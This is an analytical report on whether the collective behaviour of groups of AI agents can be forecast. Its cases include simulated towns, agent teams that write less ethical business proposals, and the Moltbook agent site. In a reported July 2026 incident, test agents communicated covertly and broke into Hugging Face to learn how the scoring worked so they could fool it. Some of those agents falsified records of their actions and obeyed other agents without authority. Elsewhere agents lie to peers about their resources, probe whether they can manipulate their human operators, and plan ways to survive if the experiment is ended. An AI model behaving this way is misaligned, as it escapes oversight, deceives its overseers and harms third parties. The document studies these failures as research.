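Monoculture also weakens the common safeguard of having several AI agents check one another's work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement, because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none reports a problem. If three independent checkers each miss a fault 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, whereas three exact copies will all miss it once in ten. An operator who sees three approvals cannot tell whether the checkers fail independently or together without having tested them on known faults.

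Someone who knew only how many employers used the same model could forecast that the employers' errors would coincide. That number alone would not be enough to forecast whom the model will wrongly reject, or how often, because those depend on the model itself, including the choices its developer made in training.

### When a few actors can change the rules

Structural forecasts usually give the direction and kind of a change but not its timing. The same competitive pressure drives both of Critch's stories, but replacing most workers takes years in the slow one, while transforming the economy takes about a year in the fast one. A government therefore could not tell from the pressure alone how soon to act. Forecasting the size of the change also requires measurements, such as the cost of oversight or the proportion of errors that different models share.

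Exceptions are most likely where someone can alter the structure. Alchian's observer could predict where the travellers would end up, but could not predict where the petrol company would build its next station without knowing what the company wanted. No single firm's wishes make much difference to the conditions for survival in a market of thousands of small firms. But when a market has only one warehouse, its owner can end a shortage by capping orders, and the most important thing to know is whether the owner wants to.

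The future of AI may resemble the warehouse more than the thousands of firms. Another participant in the debate over Critch's essay pointed out that a few governments control much of the world's wealth and an even larger share of its AI industry. These governments could slow down and still stay ahead of smaller rivals, and they would have strong reason to do so if their own AI advisers warned them of extinction. Critch was less confident that they would manage to agree. On both views, the outcome depends on what a handful of leaders want and whether they trust one another, which can't be inferred just from the fact that there is competition. The participant's argument also fails if small firms or countries can match the leaders' AI systems before the leaders act.

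Monoculture, the use of one model by many organizations, concentrates influence in a similar way. If ten employers use ten unrelated programs, each developer's decisions affect only one employer. If all ten use the same model, a single update by its developer can remove an error from every employer's hiring or introduce a new one. This makes it easier to forecast that the employers will make the same mistakes, but harder to forecast which ones without knowing the developer's intentions.

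## Testing groups of agents before release

If a developer can't predict what a group of agents will do from the agents' goals or the structure of the market, the developer can run the group and watch. A fast and exact copy of the market would give a good forecast, but trials before release are rarely exact. They may use fewer agents, invented customers, and stand-ins for the other companies' systems that the agents will meet. A trial's accuracy as a forecast depends on how much these differences change the outcome.

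### Why a test of one agent is not enough

The simplest way to test a team of agents is to test one agent and assume the team will behave the same way. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, checked this assumption by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based each of these ten tasks on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, one client wanted higher profits for a regional bank, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending.

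The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with treatment costing eight times as much as discharge.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically. For the proposals, "ethically" meant in line with the constitution of Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. A language model graded the proposals, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a single agent's proposal would be rated above a team's about 73 percent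 of the time. The difference in the language model's ratings was twice as large, at 1.74 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 89 percent. The teams' proposals therefore do seem less ethical than the single agents', but how much less depends on who rates them.

Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. But about 78 percent of it remained when the researchers compared only proposals that did the job. Judging from the transcripts, this may be because agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all, and because the others often ignored emails from an agent that objected and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

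Shen and colleagues also varied the size and structure of the consulting teams, across 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on either. The choice of model mattered much more. This table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents running the same model:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
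| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Tests on teams of the older model would have suggested a large gap for the newer one, but this forecast would have been right for only one of the three kinds of task. The newer model had therefore not fully solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, while the two OpenAI models in the study had no consistent one. The finding that teams can behave worse than their members is a good reason to test a team, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

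### Failures that nobody asked for

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for 15 kinds of group failure, many of them familiar from human organisations. They built a simulation for each, ran it repeatedly, and changed only how the agents interacted. Without being told to, sellers drifted towards high prices, and pairs of agents moved each other up a queue for cheap computing time while delaying everyone else. Agents told to behave fairly often didn't if unfair behaviour still benefited them. In group discussions, the majority could gradually win over a moderator who had started on the other side.

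Some results would be hard to guess. Agents dividing up work did worst when their instructions were moderately vague. They followed clear instructions as written and sorted out their own roles when the instructions were very vague, but with moderately vague instructions, their attempts to adapt clashed with the parts that were fixed. Tests that used only clear and very vague instructions would have missed this problem.

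Huang and colleagues define these risks as those that "cannot be predicted from any single agent in isolation". They might still be predictable from a trial of the group or from knowledge of human organisations. The researchers evidently had a good idea of what to look for, but they also designed each simulation to give a particular failure the chance to occur, so its frequency there is weak evidence of its frequency in ordinary use. The conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that designers should change how agents interact, because safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent such failures.

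### Five worlds with the same rules

Most trials last minutes or hours, which may be too short for small differences to build up. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that lasted up to 15 days. The company Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each. The town had more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, and had to earn energy to survive. They had over 120 tools, which let them send messages, vote on laws, steal and set fire to buildings, among other things. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

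All five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, every agent ran on a single model, which was different in each world. The fifth world mixed the four models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
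| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 or 352 |

The crime totals, including 352 for the mixed world, come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, an account on Emergence AI's website. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference.

The Claude agents held 332 votes on 58 proposals, approved nearly all of them, and added 32 articles to their constitution. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes and died because they did not do what they needed to survive. The worlds had the same starting conditions, so no one could have predicted from those conditions alone which world would collapse.

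The orderly Claude world is some evidence that an individual model's dispositions can carry over to a group. A forecaster who relied on Anthropic's training would have been right about crime but might have been wrong about honesty. Agents in that world told others they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when according to the records they still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such cases, the most in any world. They had counted only punches, thefts and arson as crimes, so a trial that reported crime alone would have missed the deception.

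Measuring deception was also difficult. A language model flagged 28 possible cases in the mixed world, but the researchers could confirm only 12 from the records. Some of the rest were true statements about real thefts that the model had misclassified as lies. Without these checks, the trial would have produced a misleading forecast of the agents' honesty.

### How many runs it takes

A single run can't show whether a world collapsed because of its model or by chance. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and report that the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. They do not say how many times, and all their detailed results come from one representative run per world.

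How much the repeated runs show depends on how many there were. If a world collapsed in three runs out of three, its true chance of collapse could still be as low as about 37 percent, since a world with that chance would collapse three times in a row about 5 percent of the time. By the same standard, ten collapses in ten runs would put the chance at about 74 percent or higher. The choice of model very probably affected the outcomes, because they differed so much between worlds and reportedly recurred. But the repeated runs do not provide usable probabilities, and conclusions about particular agents rest on one run each.

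One such conclusion is that the outcome was predictable early. The paper notes that the worlds' crime totals had separated within the first week and suggests that early warnings may therefore be possible. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the five worlds had died out by then. Nobody recorded a forecast after, say, three days and checked it against later runs. The company draws almost the opposite lesson on its website, that societies of agents can collapse so suddenly that people monitoring them may react too late. Only one run per world has been published, so both claims are guesses, though worth testing.

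### Whether pure groups predict a mixed one

Most deployed agents will meet agents that run on other models, so it would be useful to predict how a mixture behaves from tests of each model alone. The paper's figures allow a rough check. In single-model worlds, crimes made up 5.3 percent of Gemini agents' actions, 4.6 percent of Grok agents', 0.4 percent of GPT-5-mini agents' and none of Claude agents'. If each model had kept its rate in the mixed world, the agents there would have committed about 385 crimes. That forecast is about 60 percent higher than the paper's count of 237, but only about 9 percent higher than the website's count of 352. A forecaster would also have needed to know how many actions each agent would take, which depended on how long it survived.

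Most of the discrepancy comes from two models. Grok agents committed 10 crimes rather than the expected 105 or so, and Gemini agents committed 219 rather than about 276. Each attack in the all-Grok world may have provoked others, while an aggressive agent in the mixed world had calmer neighbours. The paper calls this suppression by the surrounding population. This explanation is plausible, but there were only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of the ten crimes.

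Emergence AI gave more attention to the opposite effect, in which well-behaved agents behave worse among badly behaved ones. It says on its website that Claude agents, peaceful on their own, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all three by the same agent. That is too few to show that the other agents changed their behaviour. The results better support the conclusion that a model's crime rate in one population may be a poor guide to its rate in another, which can be higher or lower.

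Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten had died, as the company notes in its account.

### A second experiment and doubts about realism

In September 2026, Emergence released the results of a second experiment that ran seven identical worlds for 16 days. This time the researchers added shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that agents accepted false claims from one another without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. It says they also developed a language that observers found hard to understand, and explored ways to survive when they thought people might end the experiment.

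Staged shocks are a sensible addition, because an ordinary trial may end before anything unusual happens. But to show that a shock caused a vote to kill, researchers would need to run several worlds with the shock and several without it, then compare them. Barkley's report mentions neither repeated runs nor such a comparison. Even if the results hold up, they cover only the shocks the researchers thought of.

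People disagree about what such worlds reveal about real ones. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports that the makers consider the platform the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. But Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian news article, reports that Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, has also said the results do not directly forecast the real world. A newsletter commentary also titled *Emergence World* called the first experiment a genuine advance but objected that the company had designed the tools and incentives, that each world had only ten agents, and that nobody independent had audited the results.

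The objection about tools seems the most serious. Few companies would give their agents a tool for arson, and an agent that sees one may reasonably infer that it is in a game, where burning a building harms nobody. The number of arsons would then poorly predict how the agent would treat a customer's money. Findings on whether agents keep agreements or check what they are told probably transfer better, since agents also do these things in real work.

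Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue more generally that nobody has yet built a valid society of AI agents. In their view, such a society needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and enough scale and complexity for new patterns to form. They find that each of the earlier simulations they examine has only some of these properties. Their standard is stricter than a forecaster needs, because even three buying agents can together buy all the stock in a warehouse without forming a society. They also point out that the more complex a simulation becomes, the harder it is to tell what caused the outcome. This problem applies to any trial, so a realistic one may show that a group fails without showing which change would prevent the failure.

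### A small pilot that forecasts a larger group

Other researchers have predicted much narrower outcomes with far more success. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked how many of the agents in a team actually contribute something different. Thirty agents that all give the same answer are no more informative than one. If ρ is how strongly the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones, then a team of *N* agents is worth

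*N*_eff = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

independent agents. Statisticians use the same formula when the people in a survey sample resemble one another.

Agreement may itself change as the team grows, so the researchers assumed that

ρ = *cN*^(−β).

The parameter *c* sets the overall level of agreement, and β sets how quickly agreement falls as agents join. If β is 0, agreement stays constant, and a team of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*c* independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, each new agent adds something, but less than the one before.

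On one set of difficult arithmetic problems, agents running a small Qwen model either debated their answers with each other or reconsidered them alone. With debate, *c* was 0.57 and β was nearly 0, so 30 agents were equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. Without debate, *c* was 0.34 and β was 0.25. At *N* = 30, ρ is then 0.34 × 30^(−0.25), or about 0.145, and the team is equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.145), or nearly 6, independent agents.

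Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the formula as a forecast by estimating its two parameters from teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, then predicting the results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5 percent for Qwen, 5.8 percent for a Ministral model and 11.9 percent for a Llama model. Two common alternative formulas had errors of about 32 and 73 percent for Qwen.

This is a real forecast from a small pilot, but part of it was easy. With debate, the value can change little as the group grows, because the formula gives about 1.5 at five agents and at most 1.8 at thirty. A simpler version that holds β at 0 did almost as well for Ministral and Llama. The cases without debate are a better test. The simpler version failed on these, where the value more than doubles between five agents and thirty.

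The researchers also made a prediction from theory before measuring the result. They assumed that an agent sees *k* colleagues' answers in each round of debate, and that each colleague who holds the most common answer has the same chance of persuading it. When most agents already agree, the disagreement left after *t* rounds should depend only on *k* × *t*, so seeing two colleagues in each of three rounds should have about the same effect as seeing one in each of six. In teams of ten on the arithmetic problems, all arrangements with a product of six ended with agreement between 0.56 and 0.61. The prediction was less accurate when debate lasted only one round.

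The formula predicts how varied the answers will be, not how good they are. Debate and reconsideration led to almost the same accuracy, even where they produced very different values of *N*_eff. The experiments also used exam questions and agents with identical roles, so they didn't directly test agents that compete for money. The results do suggest that mixing models could be a remedy for monoculture. When teams combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, *c* fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on one set of questions, which raised the ceiling from about 1.2 independent agents to about 1.9.

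### Choosing an arrangement for a task

A company may also want to know whether to use one agent, several working separately, or several under a coordinator. Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and elsewhere studied this choice in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the researchers fitted a predictive model across 260 configurations. An early version of the study reported that the model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of cases not used to fit it. Coordinated teams did well on tasks that agents could split up and work on at the same time, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depended on the one before.

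These results show that some properties of a group can be predicted before it runs, from facts such as the structure of the task and how well one agent does alone. The researchers tried to predict scores on tasks with clear measures of success. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the teams that met their business goals best were often also the least ethical, so a company that used such a forecast to choose how to arrange its agents could end up with a less ethical team. The company would also need to forecast how ethically the team would behave while pursuing its goals.

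### A market to practise in

Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in 2025, is closer to the grocery firms' situation. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search showed them suitable businesses, but did much worse in more realistic conditions with more options. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Microsoft's researchers estimated that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

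No customer wants the first offer regardless of quality, so a forecast based on the customers' goals would have been misleading. From the trial's results, someone could make the pattern prediction that businesses in such a market will compete on speed. The prediction would hold as long as the agents keep their bias toward first offers. If developers read the study and train the bias away, publishing the results will have made the prediction false.

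### What may not carry over to real use

A company can test its own agents, but it has to guess how other companies' agents will behave. In the rice example, a grocery firm that tested its buying agent against two copies of that agent could find no problem and still face a shortage, because a rival's agent reacts to a smaller fall in stock. The firm could instead test its agent against rivals with many different thresholds. It would then learn which thresholds are dangerous, but not which ones its rivals use.

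The population can also change after the trial. Companies update their models, new firms enter the market, and agents that lose money disappear. The results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 show that a single update can nearly remove a problem on some tasks, and another update could presumably bring one back. Changing the group size can reverse an outcome, as it did in the naming game, so a result from ten agents may not hold for a thousand. A forecast based on a trial should therefore specify the models, prompts and group sizes it covers, and the company should repeat the trial when any of them changes.

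Detecting rare failures takes long trials or many short ones. If a serious failure has a 1 percent chance of starting on any given day, a 15-day trial has only about a 14 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14). Ten such trials would have about a 78 percent chance of catching it at least once. No number of 15-day trials would reveal a problem that takes a month to develop. Emergence World also ran in real time, so a company that used it to look a month ahead would have to delay its release by a month. Running the copy faster would help, but not if the agents have to respond to live news or real customers.

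Agents may also recognise that they are being tested, as some models do when tested alone. In a group, one agent that noticed could tell the others. Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, and posted messages on a billboard to see whether it could manipulate them. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. If testers can't tell which is happening, they don't know whether their forecast is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

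The best evidence on all these problems would come from researchers running a trial of a group, publishing a forecast, and then checking the forecast against what the same group does after release. None of the studies described here did this, and no well-known study appears to have. Bertalanič and Fortuna came closest in method, but they compared small simulated teams with larger ones. The study of German petrol stations covered a real market, but it did not compare that market with an earlier trial of the same software.

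Companies that run many groups of agents could make the comparison with fairly little extra work, because they already keep logs. They would need to write down a probability for each kind of failure before every release, and keep the forecasts even for releases that went well. After a few hundred releases, they could calculate a Brier score and see whether their trials predicted failures better than the average failure rate did.

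## Which effects of real deployments were foreseen

Past deployments can also show how well people foresee collective outcomes. For each one, we can ask what the people involved wanted, what had been written about such outcomes beforehand, what happened, and whether the first explanation of it held up. These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the warnings that came true and rarely count the others. As Watts argues, what happened also tends to look inevitable afterwards.

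### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US share and futures markets, published the main findings of their joint investigation that September. The trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents, but they too had separate owners and separate aims, and reacted quickly.

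In the official account, the asset manager Waddell & Reed had the ordinary aim of protecting itself against falling prices. To do this, it set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth over $4 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

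This reselling could make the program sell faster. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until the count reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared. The firm had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The firm's aim was much the same both times, but on 6 May the program followed a different selling rule and traders were more nervous.

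There had been warnings of something similar. A presidential commission blamed the crash of October 1987 partly on computerised strategies that sold more as prices fell. In January 2010, the SEC asked in a public consultation whether many fast trading firms with similar strategies could lose money together and cause large price swings. This was a reasonable concern, but it did not quite match what happened, and nobody had attached a probability to it.

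The explanation for the 2010 flash crash changed several times. Daly recalls in *The Telltale Trade* that most people first blamed high-frequency traders, and that the official report said nearly the opposite. The exchange operator objected that Waddell & Reed's contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini trading. Even one of the regulators' commissioners, Chilton (2010), concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

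In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the flash crash of 2010. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but this did not settle what caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined records of individual orders and found it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. They thought the data fitted the official account published in 2010.

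Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues compared the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with the three previous days in the *Journal of Finance* (2017), and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Someone who had measured how these traders responded to the market earlier that week would therefore have known how they would respond during the crash, but not that the large sale was coming.

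In 2011, David Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN, a measure of imbalance between buying and selling, had signalled danger more than an hour before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated VPIN and found that it peaked only after the crash. Economists could not agree on whether there had been a usable signal, even with complete records and several years to study them.

### Moltbook

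Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, wanted his own agent to have "a purpose that was more than just managing to-dos", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). The agent built the site on his instructions. Within three days, users had registered over 150,000 agents. The agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, found a religion about crustaceans, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought the site on 10 March, according to Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026).

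The programmer Simon Willison argued that the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. The site's database was unprotected, so humans could also post as agents. The database showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate what the agents did on their own from what their owners prompted. Most agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that irregular posting indicated a human prompt. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Among the 9,838 agents with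 at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were under human influence and the rest were unclear. None of six themes that had attracted wide attention began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular agents dominated the first six hours after the site reopened, which Li attributes to regular agents having to wait for their owners to notice the outage. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular agents over the first few days, and says this is because they needed no manual reconnection. The two figures could both be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other.

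Li also takes the sevenfold fall in anti-human posts after the shutdown as a sign that people had been behind them. However, the phrase "my human", which the site's instructions had suggested to agents, also became almost four times rarer, so the shutdown evidently reduced some content for other reasons. There is good evidence that people started much of what made Moltbook famous, but not enough to say exactly how much.

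Regular posting doesn't show independence either, because an owner can write an agent's opinions into its settings and then leave it alone. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas for this reason. Lee and colleagues distinguish a society of agents from a society of the people who operate them, and they put trading programs that follow fixed strategies in the second group. Much of Moltbook probably belongs there too.

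Moltbook also shows how badly a trial can forecast real use. In a 2023 simulation by researchers at Stanford and Google, 25 agents formed relationships and organised social events. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts over 40 days and found that 91.4 percent of agents that started a thread never returned to it. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. The paper suggests that the simulated agents had been given memories, goals and a social setting, which most agents on Moltbook lacked.

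Someone who had read the site's instruction file would have forecast the agents' behavior better, because agents fetched this checklist every 30 minutes and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of the site's instruction files and identified six changes during the period. Limits on how often agents could post worked immediately. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site made it a step in the checklist. A redesign on 1 March roughly halved the number of daily posts. Agents' profiles were much less useful for forecasting, since 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile.

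These explanations came after the fact, but they are specific enough to test. If they are right, agents should ignore the next piece of advice that Moltbook's operators add outside the checklist.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone on its assigned problem, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to The Standard, 688 agents took part in the attack, and Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have reported similar escapes.

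OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on 21 July. It wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to their test problems and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI then invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them had expected to find a few separate escapes, or perhaps one agent with several helpers, and had assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers.

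The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they anticipated that the automatic scoring might reject answers obtained this way. Most of the agents that attacked were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check they anticipated, so the attack did not improve their results.

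The correction matters for prediction as well as for the historical record, because giving the agents the answers should have stopped the attack under the first explanation but would have made little difference under the second. The accounts still differ in emphasis, since OpenAI continues to list the search for solutions as a main cause.

The second explanation could also change. It rests largely on about 1,300 transcripts from a single week and on the agents' written reasoning, and some agents had experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. According to Forlini, OpenAI has not disclosed the exact prompt it gave the agents, and the wording could matter as much here as it did for the pricing agents. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full investigation of such an incident, including identifying which training runs had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

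OpenAI had some evidence before the attack. An agent left a message for others during training on 12 May, and later that month one of the company's teams noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during training. It believes the behaviour spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to work as a team. Someone with all this information could have predicted that agents would communicate in the next evaluation, though perhaps not that hundreds would attack another company.

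The difficulty of the problems may have been another clue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed. The main participants were also agents that used a great deal of reasoning. This suggests the pattern prediction that persistent agents will take greater risks when they have no acceptable way to give up. Researchers could test it by giving some groups solvable problems or permission to stop.

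In a similar test of a different factor, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the test infrastructure when given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This is better evidence than OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitoring, so detecting the same behaviour again was an easy test.

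Knowing what each agent thought of the attack would also have been a poor basis for a forecast. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but nearly all of these joined in anyway. One agent stopped because its next step seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused and left. Participation grew over several days as agents shared their findings. This resembles Granovetter's crowd, though many agents seem to have joined to gain information and not just because others had.

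### More papers on fewer topics

Unlike the previous cases, some collective effects build up without any dramatic incident. Scientists adopt AI tools to do more and better research, not to change which subjects science covers. In January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published a study in *Nature* suggesting that the tools have that effect anyway. They used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences.

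Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. The researchers measured the range by mapping papers so that similar subjects lay close together, then comparing how widely samples spread out. They think the range narrows because AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so scientists move towards the same subjects.

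If so, each scientist has a strong incentive to use AI, and the collective loss is hard to notice. A scientist who triples their output has little reason to give up AI because of a 4.63 percent narrowing that affects everyone. But the study was not an experiment, and productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so the figure of 3.02 probably overstates how much AI raises a typical user's output. The narrowing may also partly reflect which subjects were already suited to AI. The 4.63 percent figure compares AI-assisted papers with others, so science as a whole has not necessarily narrowed by that much.

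This case has the clearest earlier forecast of the four. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and that research could become a monoculture in which the questions and methods best suited to AI crowd out others. They described both the direction of the change and a reason for it. They could have been wrong, because AI might instead have helped scientists move into neglected subjects.

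Much of the research in Hao's dataset is older than Messeri and Crockett's warning, since the papers go back to 1980. By Douglas's definition, the warning can still count as a prediction if they had not seen Hao's result. It was a successful pattern prediction about what a measurement would find, without an estimate of the effect's size. Hao's result doesn't show that their further claim about understanding was right, because the range of topics does not measure how well scientists understand them.

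### Two lists of warnings

The broadest earlier warning about interacting agents is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and more than 40 co-authors published in February 2025. It describes three ways groups of agents can fail: miscoordination, where agents with shared goals fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, for example to keep prices high. The report also lists seven risk factors, each of which at least loosely matches one of the cases above.

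| Risk factor | What it covers | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | Other traders did not know why Waddell & Reed was selling |
| Network effects | Small changes in a network cause dramatic shifts | A shared channel turned isolated OpenAI agents into a group |
| Selection pressures | Competition and continual learning favour undesirable behaviour | Training reinforced cheating before the July attack |
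| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Reselling raised the volume that set Waddell & Reed's pace |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't establish trust, or use commitments for malicious ends | OpenAI agents followed orders from agents with no authority |
| Emergent agency | A group develops new goals or capabilities | OpenAI agents began to work for what they called the "swarm" |
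| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new vulnerabilities and attacks | Agents on Moltbook posted passwords and access keys |

Seven matches out of seven is fairly easy to achieve. If each factor had a 30 percent chance of seeming to fit any given bad outcome, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fit would be 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92 percent. The Flash Crash also happened 15 years before the list was written, so the list could reflect it. No entry describes the main outcome on Moltbook, which was that agents barely interacted.

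The foundation presented the list as a taxonomy, a way to sort risks so that people know what to look for, and acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. It would therefore be unfair to call the list a failed forecast. Some entries were still claims that people could reasonably have disputed. In early 2025, a sceptic could have argued that separate copies of a model would never develop goals as a group unless someone designed them to. The July incident, some 17 months later, was good evidence against that view. "Emergent agency" therefore deserves more credit as a prediction than "information asymmetries", since people have always had private information and misused it.

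A team at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin offered a more concrete set of warnings in December 2025. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, worked through one scenario about an electricity grid and another about social welfare. They described five patterns:

- trading agents that copy one another and make prices unstable
- agents that keep energy prices high without an agreement
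- chaotic markets caused by a mixture of different agents
- communication that agents develop without anyone planning it
- welfare systems that come to score citizens although nobody set out to do so

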